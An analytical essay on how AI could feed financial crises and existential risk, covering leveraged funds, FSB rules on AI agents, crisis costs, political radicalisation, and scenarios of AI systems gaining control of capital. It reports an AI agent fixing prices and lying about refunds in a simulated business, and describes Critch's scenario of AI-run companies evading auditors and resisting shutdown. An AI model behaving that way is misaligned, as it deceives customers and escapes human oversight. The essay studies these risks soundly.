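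Bailey's worries about borrowing include leveraged exchange-traded funds, which multiply the daily gains and losses of an index. For example, a fund that doubles the index and has capital of 100 holds a position of 200. If the index falls by 5%, the fund loses 10, leaving capital of 90 and a position of 190. It must then sell 10 to bring its position back to double its capital. These funds usually trade near the end of the day, so on a bad day many of them sell at about the same time.

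The FSB has gone further with its guidance on AI agents. In a June 2026 draft, it suggested human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). In the final version, published on 15 October, the FSB says firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped the draft's idea of treating agents as "synthetic employees", because they don't reason like people. Firms don't have to follow the guidance. In its July presentation *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB described the draft as a reference for boards and senior managers rather than an international standard.

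Approval triggers work well against one agent making one very large mistake, but less well against many agents making reasonable decisions at the same time. If transfers above $100,000 needed approval, 10,000 agents could still move $90,000 each without it, or $900 million in all. A lower limit would catch more of these transfers, but people would then have to check thousands of requests while the bank was running out of cash.

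## Whether a financial crisis could do lasting harm to humanity

If the safeguards fail, AI systems could turn an ordinary shock into a worldwide financial crisis. That would be a disaster for a central bank, but it would not by itself be an existential catastrophe, which has to be both permanent and drastic, though it could be the beginning of one. Economists have found that financial crises often do permanent damage, but on a much smaller scale.

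### How much output a crisis costs

In *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) used data from many rich and poor countries and found that most of the output a country loses in a financial crisis stays lost. Growth returns, but from a lower level. In *When Credit Bites Back*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2011) put Cerra and Saxena's estimate of the loss at about 7.5% of yearly output over ten years.

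Jordà and colleagues studied more than 200 recessions in 14 advanced economies between 1870 and 2008. After five years, output per person was about 4% lower following recessions that came with a banking crisis than following ordinary ones. Both kinds of recession were worse when bank lending had grown quickly in the preceding boom.

A country that has regained its income from before a financial crisis can still be poorer than it would have been without the crisis. *Recovery from Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2014) found that after 100 banking crises, income per person took about eight years on average to return to its earlier level. If income would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, it would have risen from 100 to 117 in that time, so a country that has only returned to 100 is about 15% short. The size of the gap depends on which crises a researcher picks and what she compares them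 with.

Teulings and Zubanov argue in *Is economic recovery a myth?* that small errors in a model like Cerra and Saxena's can greatly change its long-run results. Their more robust method still gives a loss of up to 9%, with no recovery within seven years and only weak signs of recovery after that.

It is less certain that finance makes the losses last. Cerra and Saxena (2017) later concluded that recessions of every type leave permanent losses on average. *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis* (Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar, 2019) found persistent losses even in countries that had no banking crisis of their own. Some banking crises also do little visible damage. Cecchetti, Kohler and Upper (2009) examined 40 in *Financial Crises and Economic Activity* and found that most, but not all, came with a sharp fall in output.

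### Why a permanent loss can still be small

An economy growing at 2% a year makes up a loss of 7.5% in about four years. If the loss is permanent, people reach every later level of income about four years later than they otherwise would. The delay is a serious loss for anyone who is poor or out of work during those years, but it is very short compared with the history of humanity.

Repeated crises could do more harm. With the same numbers, a crisis every twenty years would lower average growth from 2% to 1.6%, and a crisis every four years would stop growth altogether. This would look like Bostrom's "permanent stagnation", but only if each crisis did as much damage as the last and people didn't change the financial system after dozens of them. They could instead limit borrowing or bar AI systems from trading.

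No financial crisis on record has come close to ending civilisation. A crash mainly destroys financial claims, such as shares and loans, and leaves physical assets intact. German industrial output fell by 40% in the Great Depression and a third of the workforce was unemployed by 1933, but the machines were still in the factories and the workers still knew how to run them.

Wars kill people and destroy machines, and they reduce output more than financial crises do. Mueller (2012), in a comment also titled *Growth Dynamics*, corrected the way Cerra and Saxena had recorded civil wars and found that the average civil war reduced output by 18%, more than any other type of crisis the pair had studied. Civilisation has survived far greater losses. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people in the fourteenth century.

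The record of past crises is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If none of 100 independent crises ended in catastrophe, a standard statistical rule lets us conclude only that the chance per crisis is probably below 3%. Many past crises were also confined to one country, and none involved AI agents. The better reason to think the chance is tiny is that farms, factories and knowledge survive a fall in prices.

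### If payments stopped for months

That reasoning is least reassuring if people can't pay each other. Suppose a cyberattack, or an AI system that banks have trusted with their accounts, scrambles the records of most banks in a country. Supermarkets there hold enough food for five days. The farms are undamaged, but customers can't use their cards, the supermarkets can't pay for deliveries, and haulage firms can't buy fuel. Shops could run short of food while it rotted on the farms.

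People coped with something like this in 1970, when a labour dispute closed Ireland's main banks from May to November. Customers kept writing cheques that nobody could clear until the banks reopened, and shopkeepers and publicans decided whose cheques to accept based on what they knew of the customers. The economy kept working, but Ireland had only about three million people, many of them paid in cash, and everyone expected the banks to reopen with their records intact.

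A modern government would have to replace that trust with its own promises. It could guarantee suppliers' bills and give every adult the same weekly allowance until the banks had repaired their records. If it couldn't run even a simple payment system, it could ration food, as Britain did from 1940 to 1954. Banks with a clean copy of their accounts from the day before would lose only one day of transactions. An attacker who had quietly corrupted the copies for months would do much more harm, because nobody could prove who owned what.

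Even so, the failure would have to last for months in most of the world while governments found no substitute. An attack that also cut off electricity could kill a great many people, but most would die because pumps, refrigerators and hospitals had stopped, whether or not the banks were working.

### Multiplying the steps

Multiplying the chances of the separate steps gives the probability of the direct route from finance to catastrophe. The numbers in this example are invented:

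| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| AI causes a severe worldwide crisis that would not have happened otherwise | 10% |
| Most payments stop for months | 5% |
| Governments can't keep people supplied, and civilisation collapses | 1% |
| The survivors never rebuild | 10% |
| **All four** | **0.0005%** |

The result is one in 200,000, and halving any of the four numbers would halve it. But people know much more about some of the numbers than others. The first can't be more than ten times too low, because no probability exceeds 100%. The third could be 0.01% or 10%, which would make the result one in 20 million or one in 20,000, and no past event shows which is closer.

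If we accept Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, even a one-in-200,000 chance of losing them all means an expected loss of 50 billion lives. This doesn't make financial crises a priority, because the same multiplication applies to every other existential risk, including those that could cause disaster much more directly.

### How voters react

A financial crisis could be what Ord calls a risk factor: even if it didn't destroy civilisation itself, it could make war, dictatorship or careless AI development more likely. People who worry about finance for this reason can accept the whole scale argument, because the harm would come from what frightened or angry people did in response to the crisis.

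The best evidence concerns elections. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) collected the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced democracies between 1870 and 2014, and the dates of 103 banking crises. They sorted parties into far left, far right and others only from 1919, because earlier parties were too hard to classify.

Far-right parties won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a financial crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Far-left parties did not make similar gains. When Funke and colleagues compared the five years after a crisis with all other years, allowing for economic growth and inflation, the far-right vote was 4.9 percentage points higher. They also tracked the far-right vote for five years from the start of recessions that came with a banking crisis, and found that it rose by about 30%, equivalent to going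 from 6% to 7.8%.

Financial crises also make governing harder. After crises since 1950, governing parties lost votes and parliaments split into more parties. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary by Funke and colleagues, reports that the number of strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations also more than doubled. Most of the political effects, including the gain in far-right votes, had faded after ten years.

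A bad economy alone doesn't seem to explain this. Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect, and recessions as deep as financial ones but without a banking crisis had a much weaker one. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters see a banking crisis as somebody's fault and resent paying to rescue the banks. Voters would probably be just as angry about a crisis caused by AI systems that banks had chosen to install.

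These are averages over very different countries, and a larger far-right vote doesn't mean that democracy ends. Many of the parties that gained votes after the Second World War were populist parties that compete in elections and accept the results. The rise for 1919–38 alone is about as large, at 4.5 points, but it is statistically uncertain, and much of it comes from Germany and Italy.

### The German banks in 1931

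Germany is the case people fear repeating. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) measures part of the effect of the country's 1931 banking crisis. That July, Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, failed after a big borrower went bankrupt. A run on other banks followed, and the government closed all the banks for three weeks.

Danatbank had been more important in some places than in others. Doerr and colleagues traced the banks used by 5,610 companies and compared 209 cities. They counted a city as exposed if it had a Danatbank branch or if companies tied to the bank owned an above-average share of local business assets. Between 1928 and 1934, income fell by 14% in the average city, and Danatbank's failure reduced incomes in exposed cities by a further 7.8 percentage points.

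From September 1930 to July 1932, the Nazi vote share rose by about 17 percentage points on average. The rise was 2.9 points larger in exposed cities than in otherwise similar ones. Nazi support had not been growing any faster in exposed cities before the failure, which makes it more likely that the failure caused the difference.

Lost income explains only a small part of the Nazis' extra gains in cities exposed to Danatbank. Cities that depended on Dresdner Bank, which also failed, lost about as much income but showed no extra swing to the Nazis. One possible reason for the difference is that Nazi propaganda blamed the crisis on Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, who was Jewish. In cities that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi vote, compared with 1.9 points elsewhere. Exposed cities also persecuted Jews more after 1933, although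 that result is statistically weaker.

This is strong evidence that a bank failure changed how people voted, but the measured effect is small compared with the Nazis' total gain. About 46% of the cities were exposed, so an extra 2.9 points in those cities accounts for only about 1.3 points of the average 17-point rise. The true effect may have been much larger, because the crisis frightened people everywhere, and a comparison between cities can't detect a change they all shared.

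The Nazis lost support in the election of November 1932, but President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor the following January. The United States also had a severe banking crisis in those years, and it elected Franklin Roosevelt and remained a democracy. Germany's crisis made dictatorship more likely, but dictatorship also required a movement ready to exploit the crisis and politicians willing to let that movement into government.

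### From a bad election to a catastrophe

Hitler's rule led to genocide and a war that killed more than 60 million people. This episode is the best support for the risk-factor argument, but even it was not an existential catastrophe. The dictatorship lasted twelve years, and by the mid-1950s West German output per person had passed its pre-war level.

Two things could make a similar sequence worse today. Countries now own about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and there were none in 1931. A future dictator might also be harder to remove if AI systems replaced soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Both are reasons to fear war and dictatorship more, whatever causes them, but they don't show that a financial crisis makes either much more likely.

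Research on whether economic downturns lead to war is thin and disputed. One well-known study of sub-Saharan Africa used rainfall to test whether falling incomes lead to civil conflict, because dry weather hurts farmers and isn't caused by politics. The study concluded that falling incomes made conflict more likely. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Ciccone 2011) found that this result came from unusually high rainfall two years before the fighting, not from drought. In the latest data Ciccone had, rainfall and conflict were unrelated. Even a firm finding about civil conflict would be weak evidence about war between nuclear powers.

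Financial crises have damaged cooperation between governments in some cases and prompted it in others. In 1931 a dispute between France and Germany over war reparations and Germany's planned customs union with Austria ended any hope of foreign help for the German central bank. Countries then raised tariffs, and by 1933 German exports had fallen by more than 60%. Poor cooperation and the crisis had made each other worse. In 2008, by contrast, the US Federal Reserve lent foreign central banks more than $500 billion so that they could supply their own banks with dollars. Because a financial crisis is a shared problem, it may lead governments that trust one another a little to work together more closely.

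### A calculation for the risk factor

As a risk factor, finance adds

rise in the chance of a crisis × extra existential risk from each crisis

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of a severe worldwide crisis by 10 percentage points, and that such a crisis adds 0.5 percentage points to existential risk. AI would then add 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 percentage points to existential risk by this route, or one in 2,000. That is a hundred times the figure for the direct route, which is why the risk-factor argument deserves more attention.

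But almost everything depends on the 0.5. If war were the only danger, a crisis could add 0.5 points by raising the chance of a war between great powers by 5 points, provided that one such war in ten ended humanity's future. Other assumptions give very different totals, shown here in percentage points:

| A crisis raises the chance of war by | One war in 10 is existential | One in 100 | One in 1,000 |
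|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 points | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If AI raised the chance of a crisis by 20 percentage points instead of 10, every total in the table would only double. But the top-left total is a thousand times the lowest total above zero.

There have been too few worldwide financial crises to tell from history which row is right. Suppose the chance of a great-power war were 5% in a normal period and 10% after a worldwide crisis. To detect that difference reliably, a researcher would need more than 400 such crises and as many comparable periods without one, but there have been only a handful of these crises in the past 150 years. There is even less evidence about which column is right, since no war has ended humanity's future and great powers have never fought a nuclear war.

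A 5-point increase in the chance of war looks high for an average crisis, since even the severe, worldwide crisis of 2008 did not lead to war between great powers. But the estimate leaves out dictatorship and weaker safety work, which would add some risk. Someone who puts the total at 0.05 points and someone who puts it at 0.0005 disagree about politics, and at present neither can prove the other wrong.

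### If the crash also slows AI

A financial crisis could even lower existential risk if it delayed advanced AI, which some people think is the largest such risk. Suppose a crisis adds 0.5 points of risk through war and politics, but also delays the most dangerous AI systems by two years, and each extra year of preparation removes 0.3 points. Total risk then falls by 0.1 points. If the delay is only one year, total risk rises by 0.2 points.

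Those numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard even to guess. The delay could be short if developers bought failed companies' chips, and it would help only if the extra time were useful. Safety researchers often depend on the same companies and wealthy donors as everyone else in AI, and could lose their funding at the same time. Governments would have more time to write rules for AI, but they would also be busy with the banks and, if Funke and colleagues are right, would have weaker majorities and more divided parliaments.

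A government might pay for AI development itself, to revive the economy or keep up with a rival's army. Development might then continue at nearly the same speed but with more secrecy, and researchers in different countries would find it harder to warn each other about dangerous results.

The effect depends largely on the kind of crash. Funke and colleagues counted only banking crises and deliberately left out stock market crashes. If AI shares collapsed and most of the losses fell on shareholders, as in the technology bust of 2001, AI development could slow without the political damage that follows bank failures. A banking crisis that began outside the AI industry could turn voters against their governments while the most profitable technology companies kept building data centres out of their own earnings. The stock market crash might well lower total risk, but it is hard to see how the banking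 crisis would.

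## Whether AI systems could come to control capital

Finance and AI could also do lasting harm without a crash. Markets could work smoothly and most people could grow richer while AI systems gradually took over the decisions about where money goes.

In the simplest version, one AI system trades so well that it ends up with much of the world's wealth. Money would help it pursue almost any goal by buying computing power, labour and influence. If it started with $1 million and doubled its money every year, it would have about $1 billion after ten years and just over $1 trillion after twenty.

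### Why a trading strategy stops growing

A good trading strategy works only with a limited amount of money, which traders call its capacity. A program that finds a share selling for 99 when it is worth 100 can buy a few thousand shares at that price. Buying a few million pushes the price up to 100, and the profit disappears.

Biologists use a formula called logistic growth for a population that is filling its habitat, and it fits this case too:

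growth rate = r × (1 − wealth / capacity)

Here r is the growth rate when the strategy is still small. At half of capacity the return is half of r, and at full capacity it is zero. The table uses an invented capacity of $10 billion.

| Years | Doubling every year | With a capacity of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5 | $32 million | $32 million |
| 10 | $1.02 billion | $0.93 billion |
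| 15 | $33 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 20 | $1,049 billion | $9.9 billion |

The two columns are almost the same for the first ten years, so a brilliant early record says little about where growth will stop.

In this example the yearly profit peaks at about $1.7 billion, when the system has $5 billion in the strategy. Beyond that, adding money lowers the total profit. Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, seems to have faced the same problem with its Medallion fund, one of the most profitable in history. It limited the fund to roughly $10 billion and regularly paid out the profits.

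An AI system could also invest its profits elsewhere. If it put $1.7 billion a year into ordinary investments that earned 5%, it would need almost 70 more years to reach $1 trillion. It could look for new strategies instead, but it would need about a hundred strategies of this size, and rival systems would be looking for the same ones. Even $1 trillion is only about 0.2% of the world's household wealth.

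### Tests with real money

So far AI systems have had trouble running small shops. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run one in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and set prices, but it also sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost money. With newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped making losses later that year. A similar AI-run vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom lost hundreds of dollars after journalists persuaded it to give away its stock.

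AI models did no better at trading. In October 2025, a company called Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for a little over two weeks. Two made money, with the best gaining about 22%. The other four each lost between about 30% and 60%, and the six together lost more than a quarter of their money. Results from such a short period of trading with borrowed money mostly reflect luck, so they are weak evidence of the models' trading skill.

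AI models are quickly getting better at running simulated businesses. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a simulated year of running a vending machine, partly by fixing prices with competitors and lying about refunds. Stronger models have appeared since. But running one simulated machine for a year is still very far from running a large company, whose customers may sue and whose suppliers may go bankrupt.

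### Owning money and directing it

No major country lets an AI system own property. The money from Claude's shop belonged to the companies that ran the test. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal. Tokens from fans later brought its holdings to more than $1 million, but the chatbot's creator held the wallet.

Gaps in the law may allow an AI system to control a company. Shawn Bayern, an American legal scholar, has argued that a person could set up a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then leave it without any human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. An AI system that knew the password to a cryptocurrency wallet could spend the money without legally owning it. But to buy a factory, it would have to deal with sellers, banks and courts, any of which could refuse.

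An AI system could direct far more money by managing it for other people than a trading program could earn. BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager, invests more than $10 trillion for its clients. If firms like this let AI systems choose the investments, those systems would direct that money without breaking any law or even having money as a goal. The ban on AI ownership therefore does little to stop AI systems from controlling capital. It matters more why owners would hand over these decisions, and whether they could take them back.

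### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about how competition could lead to AI systems controlling capital. Software companies develop an assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it make faster and better deals, and the others fall behind. Eventually a group of almost fully automated companies in mining, building, energy and manufacturing, which Critch calls the production web, can supply everything the group needs.

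For a long time people benefit, because the web of companies sells them excellent goods at very low prices. Banks run by humans are too slow for this web, so the companies start paying one another in digital currencies, and auditors lose track of their activities. Competition law can't help much because it mainly addresses harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time people realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, water and other things that people need but machines don't.

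In another version, the banks automate instead, and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract the web, their economies boom, and other countries copy them or lose importance, but the ending is the same. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and he soon rejoins them. Fixing one AI system or closing one company would therefore achieve little while the competition continued.

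The least convincing part of the story is that people lose the ability to stop the web of automated companies. These companies would still need land, building permits and connections to the electricity grid, which governments can refuse. Competition also does not always weaken safety rules. Critch accepts that companies have sometimes raced to improve their standards. After the 2008 financial crisis, countries that competed fiercely for banking business still agreed on stricter capital rules for banks.

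### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. People influence institutions by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials can't treat them too badly. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If machines did the work, people would lose much of the influence that comes from being needed, even if everyone kept the right to vote.

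Competition could put AI systems in control of most capital even if no one is forced to use them. Suppose half of all capital belongs to owners who let AI systems invest it and earn 12% a year, and the other half to owners who insist on human managers and earn 8%. If everyone reinvests everything, the second group owns a third of the total after 20 years and 14% after 50. If the AI systems earn 30% instead, the second group owns about 2% after 20 years. The speed of the change depends heavily on how much more the AI systems earn, and with the smaller gap most people would have decades to react.

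The first group of owners could still dismiss their AI systems, though at first this would cost them 4% a year. Dismissing the systems would become harder once nobody remembered how to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop that could speed up this loss of skill. If students expect AI to do a job, fewer of them train for it, and the shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to use AI.

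People could lose economic power to AI in two ways. In relative disempowerment, they stay comfortable but lose influence. For example, if consumers' spending doubled from 70 to 140 while the whole economy grew from 100 to 2,000, their share would fall from 70% to 7%. They would be twice as rich, but most companies would have little reason to cater to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies also outbid people for land and energy. A family whose income had doubled would be worse off if its food, rent and heating cost four times as much.

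### What owners, customers and voters could do

Customers have power over companies only while they have money to spend. Companies need buyers to make a profit, but those buyers can be other companies. For example, a mine could sell metal to a factory that sold robots back to the mine. Human owners would still receive the profits and could spend them as they liked, so demand for goods that people want would vanish only if the owners reinvested nearly everything or lost control of their companies.

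An owner can also replace an AI system, which works well against one that steals or performs badly. But she would probably replace it with another AI system, because going back to people would cost too much. Every owner could then control her own system while people in general still depended on AI.

Governments could tax the profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would move the problem from companies to governments. They compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to states funded by oil, which often ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Citizens who lived on payments from such a government would also be in a weak position to complain. Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund now worth about $2 trillion. This suggests it would be much easier to set up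 such a fund before most people lost their jobs than afterwards.

Governments could also require human approval for important decisions, or stop AI systems from owning assets. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but call them stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profits, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries without the rule could grow faster. Most regulation has these problems, though, and governments can keep a stopgap in place for a long time by renewing it. Rich AI companies could also pay for political campaigns against the rules, which is a harder problem.

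People would probably object long before any of this was complete. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Kasirzadeh, for describing only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out resistance, so that in their accounts society slides into disaster without a serious fight.

This objection is strong but a little overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But they don't show that this influence would always be stronger than the backlash. Jedlička adds that resistance has its own dangers. Fear of advanced AI could cause a violent conflict before the technology arrives, just as fear that a bank will fail can make it fail.

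### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh describes how a slow loss of control and a sudden crisis might combine. In an imagined 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for a basic income, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have destroyed people's trust in the news, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Civilisation survives all of this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

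In this story the blackout causes the financial crash, and most of the deaths would come from war and the failure of basic services. Finance matters mainly before the blackout, because poverty and inequality have left people angry and governments weak. That makes finance a risk factor, so how much it adds to the danger is uncertain.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more connected. She cites COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connections helped people recover. Scientists in several countries developed vaccines within a year, and by 2021 the world economy was producing more than before the pandemic. Her account also depends on many problems getting worse at once without any of them provoking an effective response, and she leaves the question of how likely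 that is to later research.

### When machines build machines

How quickly AI-run companies could outgrow everyone else depends on what happens when they reinvest their profits. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, begin with a simple model in which machines do a share *a* of all tasks and technology improves at a rate *g*. In the long run, output per person grows at the rate

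growth = g / (1 − a)

This is the loop-gain formula again, with *a* as the gain. Better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in more machines, and those machines raise output further. If technology improves by 1.2% a year, growth is 1.8% when machines do a third of the tasks, 2.4% when they do half, and 12% when they do nine-tenths. The formula gives no growth rate when machines do all the tasks, because that would mean dividing by zero.

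At that point the economy no longer grows at a steady rate. Suppose machines worth 100 produce 30 a year, their owners reinvest 30% of that, or 9, and machines worth 5 wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 4% a year, and if technology improves by 2% a year, output grows by about 6%. After 35 years, machines worth 100 produce 60, so the growth rate is 15%, and after another 35 years it is 33%. Ordinarily a shortage of workers prevents this, since a second tractor is not much use to a farmer with nobody to drive it.

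Growth could speed up even more if machines also did all the research. In a made-up example, technology takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. The whole series adds up to only 50 years, so output in the formula becomes infinite by then. A real economy would run short of energy, materials or something else first. Aghion and colleagues show that in some models such an explosion can happen when machines do only a little more than half of the tasks, but only if more of one task can fairly easily make up for a shortage of another.

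### The tasks that hold growth back

When AI does part of a job, the tasks left to people often limit how much output can grow. Economists call these tasks weak links. Suppose that builders spend half of their working hours designing houses and the other half putting them up. If AI does all the designing instantly and for free, the builders can put up at most twice as many houses. If AI does 90% of the work, they can put up at most ten times as many.

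Weak links also protect wages. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so that they eventually do almost everything. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because whatever machines make becomes so cheap that people spend most of their money on the few things that still need human work.

This is a serious problem for the argument that people will lose their influence as machines take over more work, because AI doing 99% of the tasks would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a future in which the share of tasks done by humans reaches zero by a fixed date, and wages rise at first and then collapse. Their prediction looks like Aghion and colleagues' for years and differs only at the end. But Aghion and colleagues note that the workers' share of income can fall to zero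 in their model too if automation is fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. In their model, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the past pattern of automation, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has. They call these results preliminary, and they identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they describe as heroic.

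Others expect weak links to stop limiting growth much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case Jones considers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps differ mainly over how seriously to take bottlenecks. Past data can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier machine could learn almost any office job. Even if AI systems did office work perfectly, slow physical processes such as concrete drying could still be bottlenecks.

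The risks from AI could be high even if economic growth is slow. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. AI has to improve nearly every link to make the economy grow much faster, but a criminal who uses it to hack the financial system only has to break one.

### What interest rates suggest

If investors expected any of this soon, it should show up in the price of borrowing. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that people who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would then have to offer savers a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In a simple version of the theory,

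real interest rate = impatience + growth in spending per person + yearly risk of extinction

With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. With growth of 30% it would be 31%.

Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were far below that. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or the markets were badly wrong. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), makes the same argument for both good and bad outcomes.

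The interest rate on thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about 1.5% when the post appeared to about 2.5% at the end of 2025. Investors may have begun to expect more from AI, but heavy government borrowing or AI companies' own demand for loans could also explain the rise.

The test is also not very sensitive. At a real rate of 3%, a promise of $100 in thirty years costs about $41 today. Suppose investors come to see a 10% chance that AI will make the money almost worthless to them by then, because they will be either immensely rich or dead. They will pay about 10% less, or $37, which raises the rate only to about 3.4%. If they put the chance at 50%, the rate rises to about 5.4%. So rates of around 2.5% are good evidence that investors don't consider such a future likely, but we can't tell from them whether investors put the chance at 10% or at zero.

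Some economists doubt the theory that the prospect of transformative AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mainly brought more of the same goods, an extra dollar would matter little to a rich person, so people who expected to be rich would have less reason to save. But if it brought treatments that added decades to people's lives, many would save as much as they could to afford them, and rates could stay low. Rates could also stay low if the owners of AI companies received nearly all the gains, because most other savers would not expect to be richer.

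Investors who think the market is wrong cannot easily correct it either. They could borrow at today's low rates, but they might have to wait ten years to be proved right, and their lenders could demand more collateral long before then.
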